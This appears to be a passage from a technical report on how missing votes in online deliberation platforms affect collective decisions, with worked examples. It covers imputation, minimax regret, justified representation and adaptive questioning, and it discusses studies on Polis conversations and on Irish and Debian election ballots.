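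Keeping the number of camps fixed makes a low index ambiguous in another way. It could mean that people switched sides, or that the completed matrix really has two camps and the algorithm had to split one to produce three. Lequeu and colleagues chose the number that best separates the recorded votes. Sparse votes are an unreliable basis for that choice too, since when Gelauff regrouped complete Polis conversations, the number of camps often differed from the published one.

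### Collecting the missing votes

Most of these difficulties would disappear if some participants voted on everything. A test for imputation needs such complete votes, together with a record of the gaps that arise in ordinary use. An organiser could collect both from the same people:

1. Choose 400 participants at random and let them use the platform as usual, recording every proposition they see and every one they skip.
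2. Draw 50 propositions by chance, including some that arrived late or attracted few votes.
3. Pay the 400 people to vote on all of the 50 that they have not yet voted on, and ask them again about a few that they have.
4. Give the models only the votes from ordinary use, by these 400 and by everyone else.
5. Compare the completed matrix with the 400 people's real votes.

This design would yield 20,000 votes, about a fifth of the total from the French consultation. Nearly all would be new, because French participants had voted on only 2% of the propositions. Unlike an audit that asks each person about one proposition, the design would also show which opinions the same people tend to hold.

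The organiser would know true support among the 400 exactly, so would not need an interval based on self-selected votes. A model that correctly inferred lower support among people who had skipped a proposition would get credit for it. With five groups of 80 people, the noise in consensus distortion would fall from about 18 points to about 9 for a model that has only each group's support. Any two people would have voted on the same 50 propositions, so the organiser could form camps from 25 and check them on the other 25.

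Some of the 400 will refuse, and the organiser has to follow them up as in any audit. Payment may change the answers, because people who would normally skip a proposition might feel obliged to take a side. The questionnaire should therefore keep the "pass" button if the platform has one, and the organiser should pay people for finishing, whatever they press.

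## Whether the collective decision survives the missing votes

A consultation usually ends in a choice. The organiser sends one proposition to a ministry, publishes a top ten or a list of consensus statements, or picks a short set meant to represent every camp. Errors in the support shares don't always change that choice. An error of 2 points can swap two propositions with 51% and 50% support, but two with 80% and 40% stay in the same order even if both estimates are off by 15 points.

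Long lists often contain many propositions with similar support. In the French consultation, a proposition with 60% support and the average 185 votes has a typical sampling error of 3.6 points, and many of the 559 propositions may lie that close to the cut-off for a top ten. The winner's estimated support also tends to be too high. If ten propositions all had true support of 60%, the highest estimate would average about 65.5%, because picking the highest favours propositions whose support was overestimated.

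### Possible and necessary winners

In this invented consultation with 1,000 participants, the proposition with the most agrees goes to the ministry:

| | Agree | Disagree | No vote | Support among voters | Possible number of agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media lessons | 540 | 360 | 100 | 60% | 540 to 640 |
| Fines | 280 | 120 | 600 | 70% | 280 to 880 |
| Identity checks | 200 | 500 | 300 | 29% | 200 to 500 |

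The last column applies the earlier bounds on a single share to each proposition. A completion is one way of filling in all the missing votes. A possible winner wins under at least one completion, and a necessary winner wins under all of them. Identity checks are not a possible winner, because they can reach at most 500 agrees and media lessons already have 540. A model could therefore get all 300 missing votes on identity checks wrong without affecting the decision. Media lessons and fines are both possible winners, so there is no necessary winner yet.

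*Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) extends these definitions to sets of options. If an organiser finds a set that wins however the missing votes are filled in, they don't need to collect any more votes, but finding such a set can take an impractical amount of computing.

These definitions do little to narrow down the winner when data are sparse. With 98% of the votes missing, almost every proposition in the French consultation is a possible winner.

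### Choosing cautiously

Minimax regret still gives an answer when there is no necessary winner. Lu and Boutilier proposed it for elections with incomplete ballots in 2011. The regret of a choice is how far it could fall short of the best alternative under the worst completion, and the method picks the option with the smallest regret:

- Media lessons could stay at 540 while fines reach 880, a regret of 340.
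- Fines could stay at 280 while media lessons reach 640, a regret of 360.
- Identity checks could stay at 200 while fines reach 880, a regret of 680.

The cautious choice is therefore media lessons, even though fines have more support among people who voted on them.

This caution works badly on a platform where new propositions keep arriving. Once two or more propositions have no disagrees yet, the worst case is that everyone agrees with one of them. Each proposition's regret is then the number of participants minus its recorded agrees, so the proposition with the most recorded agrees wins. A proposition with 300 agrees and 300 disagrees would beat one with 180 agrees and 20 disagrees, perhaps only because the platform showed it to more people.

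When voters rank only some of the options, a cautious method can choose one that could not win if the ballots were complete. Bentert and Skowron (2020), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, give an example with five candidates and four voters. Each ballot gives 3 points to the first choice, 1 point to each of the next three and none to the last. The voters have four different favourites but the same second choice, and none of them has ranked the other three candidates. The shared second choice is certain to get 4 points, while each favourite might get only 3, so a method closely related to minimax regret picks the second choice. But at least two of the favourites will get 5 points or more, however the voters complete their ballots. Some organisers might still want the compromise candidate, but they could not present it as the winner under complete ballots.

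### Repeating the decision on many completed matrices

Worst-case analysis considers every possible completion of the vote matrix, however unlikely. An analyst who trusts a model's estimates of which completions are likely can instead use multiple imputation, which involves drawing thousands of completed matrices from the model, repeating the decision on each and reporting how often each outcome wins.

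The simplest model for the example assumes that non-voters agree as often as voters do, apart from uncertainty about the exact rates. The other rows apply the sensitivity analysis described earlier to all three propositions:

| Non-voters' agreement compared with voters' | Fines win | Media lessons win |
|---|---|---|
| Same | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10 points lower | over 99% | under 1% |
| 15 points lower | 90% | 9% |
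| 20 points lower | 49% | 49% |
| 25 points lower | 9% | 90% |

The remaining draws are ties. The 99.9% in the first row holds only if the assumption about non-voters is true, so an organiser who saw only that row might overstate how certain fines were to win. The full table shows that the decision changes when non-voters are about 20 points less favourable than voters.

Drawing missing votes at random according to their inferred probabilities also matters when the decision is a set of opinions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of choosing a few representative opinions from Remesh dialogues, in which most votes are inferred probabilities. It counts a probability above 50% as agreement and measures how many people agree with none of the chosen opinions. This cut-off can badly distort that count. Someone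 with a 40% chance of agreeing with each of five chosen opinions counts as unrepresented, but has a 92% chance of agreeing with at least one if the five chances are independent.

Hafid and colleagues repeated their experiments on a virtual UK citizens' assembly with no missing votes and reached the same conclusions, including that methods designed for proportional representation leave fewer people unrepresented when the list is very short. This is good evidence about which selection methods work better, but it does not show that a particular list chosen from inferred votes matches the one real votes would have produced.

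### Filling in real ballots

A direct test needs elections in which the complete ballots are known. In 2015, Doucette, Larson and Cohen, in *Conventional Machine Learning for Social Choice*, used eleven: three Irish constituencies in the 2002 general election and eight votes held by Debian, a free-software project. Voters ranked as many candidates as they liked. The test had five steps:

1. Measure how many candidates voters ranked in each election.
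2. Discard the incomplete ballots and treat the result from the complete ones as the truth.
3. Delete the lower ranks from these ballots at random, in the proportions measured in step 1.
4. Predict each missing rank from the candidates ranked above it, using logistic regression.
5. Find the winner with the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them on a ballot.

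They repeated the deletion 100 times per election. The deletion could change the winner in only six of the eleven elections. In five of those, imputation recovered the true winner every time. In the sixth, Debian's 2007 leadership election, it gave the runner-up as the winner in about a quarter of the runs. The margin was so small that swapping two neighbouring candidates on about ten ballots would have closed it.

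Minimax regret always chose the winner in that close election, but it chose the runner-up in Meath and almost always the third-placed candidate in Dublin West. It was better than imputation at recovering the full order of candidates in Meath and Dublin North, where voters had left many of the lower ranks empty. In *Social Choice for Partial Preferences Using Imputation*, Doucette later extended the tests to more than 50,000 group decisions generated from electoral data and again found that imputation led to better decisions than competing methods.

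These results are encouraging for ballots with gaps of this kind. However, the deletion did not depend on whom a voter supported, so the test provides little evidence about votes that are missing selectively. The test also included only voters who had ranked every candidate, and people who rank only one or two may think differently. As a partial check, Doucette and colleagues compared the complete ballots with all the original ballots and found the same winner in ten of the eleven elections.

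They also showed that the wrong candidate is expected to win if a model overstates the runner-up's support relative to the winner's by more than the margin of victory. An evaluator of a consultation can make the same comparison, using the error in the estimated gap between the top two propositions. The separate errors for each proposition matter only through their effect on that gap.

### Imputation as a voting rule

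Doucette and colleagues also proved that filling in ballots with any classification algorithm is equivalent to applying some voting rule. The three-proposition example shows what this can mean in practice:

| Treatment of missing votes | Media lessons | Fines | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count recorded agrees only | **540** | 280 | 200 |
| Fill in at the voters' rate | 600 | **700** | 286 |
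| Fill in the majority vote | 640 | **880** | 200 |

Filling in the missing votes at the voters' rate of agreement means choosing the proposal with the highest share of agrees among its voters, instead of the one with the most agrees. Each of the 400 people who voted on fines then counts as 2.5 people, while each of the 900 who voted on media lessons counts as only 1.1. An organiser might have good reasons to prefer this rule, but should choose it openly and before seeing the results.

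The equivalence also means that a well-known theorem about voting rules applies, so any method of this kind without randomness will sometimes give people a reason to vote insincerely. Someone who understands the model could cast votes partly to influence how it fills in other people's missing votes.

### A list that represents every large group

The propositions with the most agree votes can all belong to one camp. If 51% of participants support one set of propositions and 49% support another, a list of the most popular propositions contains nothing from the second set.

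*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defines a minimum standard that rules this out. Given n participants, a list of k propositions provides justified representation if every group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same proposition includes at least one member who agrees with something on the list. For 1,000 participants and a list of five, the standard covers such groups of 200 or more. It is weak, because one satisfied member is enough for the whole group, but with complete votes a list that meets it always exists.

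In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern and colleagues studied how to choose a list of propositions that represents the participants when each person votes on only a few. This is difficult because the level of support for each proposition does not show which propositions the same people support. Suppose half the participants agree only with proposition 1, and the other half agree only with 2 and 3. All three have 50% support, but a list of two must include proposition 1, or half the participants will have no proposition they agree with. If nobody has voted on more than one of the three, the votes cannot distinguish them, and a random choice of two leaves out proposition 1 a third of the time.

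Votes on random propositions rarely cover the right combinations. If each of the 8,968 French participants had voted on twelve random propositions, about four people would have voted on both propositions in any given pair. Only about one in fifteen groups of three propositions would have had even one person vote on all three. When the platform fixes all questions in advance, the number of participants needed to guarantee justified representation grows at least with the square of the number of propositions for a list of two, and at least with the cube for a list of six. For some longer lists, it grows at least with the eleventh power, so doubling the number of propositions would multiply the number of participants needed by about 2,000.

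Adaptive questioning avoids this growth. The platform starts with a draft list and asks each new participant about everything on it plus a few other propositions. The platform swaps propositions on the list for others when the answers show that this would better serve poorly represented people. The number of participants needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of propositions.

The guarantee is still impractical. The formula in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* requires more than four billion participants for 95% certainty when each person casts twenty votes and the list contains five of 197 propositions. The formula covers the worst case, and real conversations are much easier. Halpern and colleagues tried a version that needs fewer votes on thirteen Polis conversations, with at most 1,000 participants casting twenty votes each. It met a sufficient condition for a stronger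 form of justified representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular propositions met the condition in only 62%, even with everyone's votes.

However, matrix factorisation filled in many of those votes. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) also used artificially completed Polis data, for the related goal of choosing a list in which as many people as possible agree with at least one proposition. With about twenty votes per person, its adaptive methods reached 85–95% of the coverage possible with complete votes. When 10% of the answers were also wrong at random, this fell to 70–80%. With complete votes and the same random errors, it was 95–97%. A list can apparently remain good despite many scattered errors, but an imputation model often errs in the same direction for a whole group, and this test did not include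 errors of that kind.

Adaptive questioning also makes the recorded votes less representative, which makes support shares harder to estimate. Halpern and colleagues suggest splitting each participant's questions between two selection methods, one of which could be random.

### What extra questions buy

Once a voter has ranked every option that can still win, their further answers can't affect the result. For example, 101 people might rank twenty options, with fifty putting media lessons first and fines second, fifty putting them in the reverse order, and one putting media lessons second to last and fines last. Under the Borda count, that last person decides the election. Asking everyone for their next favourite until the winner is certain takes 1,919 questions. But after two questions each, only media lessons and fines can still win, and a hundred people have already ranked both. Questioning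 only the last person from then on reduces the total to 219.

*The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) builds a method on this idea. Shah and Yu tested it on at least 7,000 real sets of rankings for each of several voting rules. It typically needed about twice as many questions as the minimum that could have proved the winner in hindsight. The method needs people to be available for further questions, and Shah and Yu leave the votes that Polis and Remesh collect to future work.

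Often a good candidate is enough, even if it may not be the winner. In simulations with 50 candidates, Bentert and Skowron found that a few hundred voters, each comparing two random candidates, were usually enough to find a candidate whose Borda score was close to the winner's.

Collecting more answers does not help if the question is of the wrong kind. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations ranking options a, b and c. In one, all six possible orders are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every comparison of two options comes out 50–50 in both populations, so no number of such comparisons can tell scattered opinions from two opposing camps. Asking people for their favourite of the three can, because nobody in the divided population chooses b. But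 questions about more options are harder to answer. Ouaguenouni and colleagues find that full rankings are efficient when participants are few but willing to work, and that shorter questions suit large crowds.

### When to ask instead of inferring

An organiser can start by finding the point at which the decision would change. In the three-proposition example, fines are certain to win if more than 360 of the 600 people who did not vote on them agree, because media lessons cannot get more than 640 agrees. The organiser needs to know whether agreement among those 600 exceeds 60%. A model trained on the other 400 people's votes cannot establish this, but a small random sample might. If 80 of the 600 answer and 56 of them (70%) agree, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and fines win even at the lower end. To be certain of the result, the organiser would need about 516 answers at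 the same rate of agreement. In either case, the organiser does not need to ask anyone about identity checks.

Asking is less worthwhile when the true result is very close. Suppose 55% of the 600 would agree with fines, and media lessons would get 600 agrees if everyone voted. Fines would then win by 610 to 600. Even with everyone's vote on media lessons, the organiser would need answers about fines from about 510 of the 600 people to establish the winner at the usual 95% level. Doucette and colleagues suggest declaring a tie or asking voters for more information in races like Debian's. Here the organiser could send both propositions to the ministry, since the wrong choice would have only ten fewer agrees among 1,000 people.
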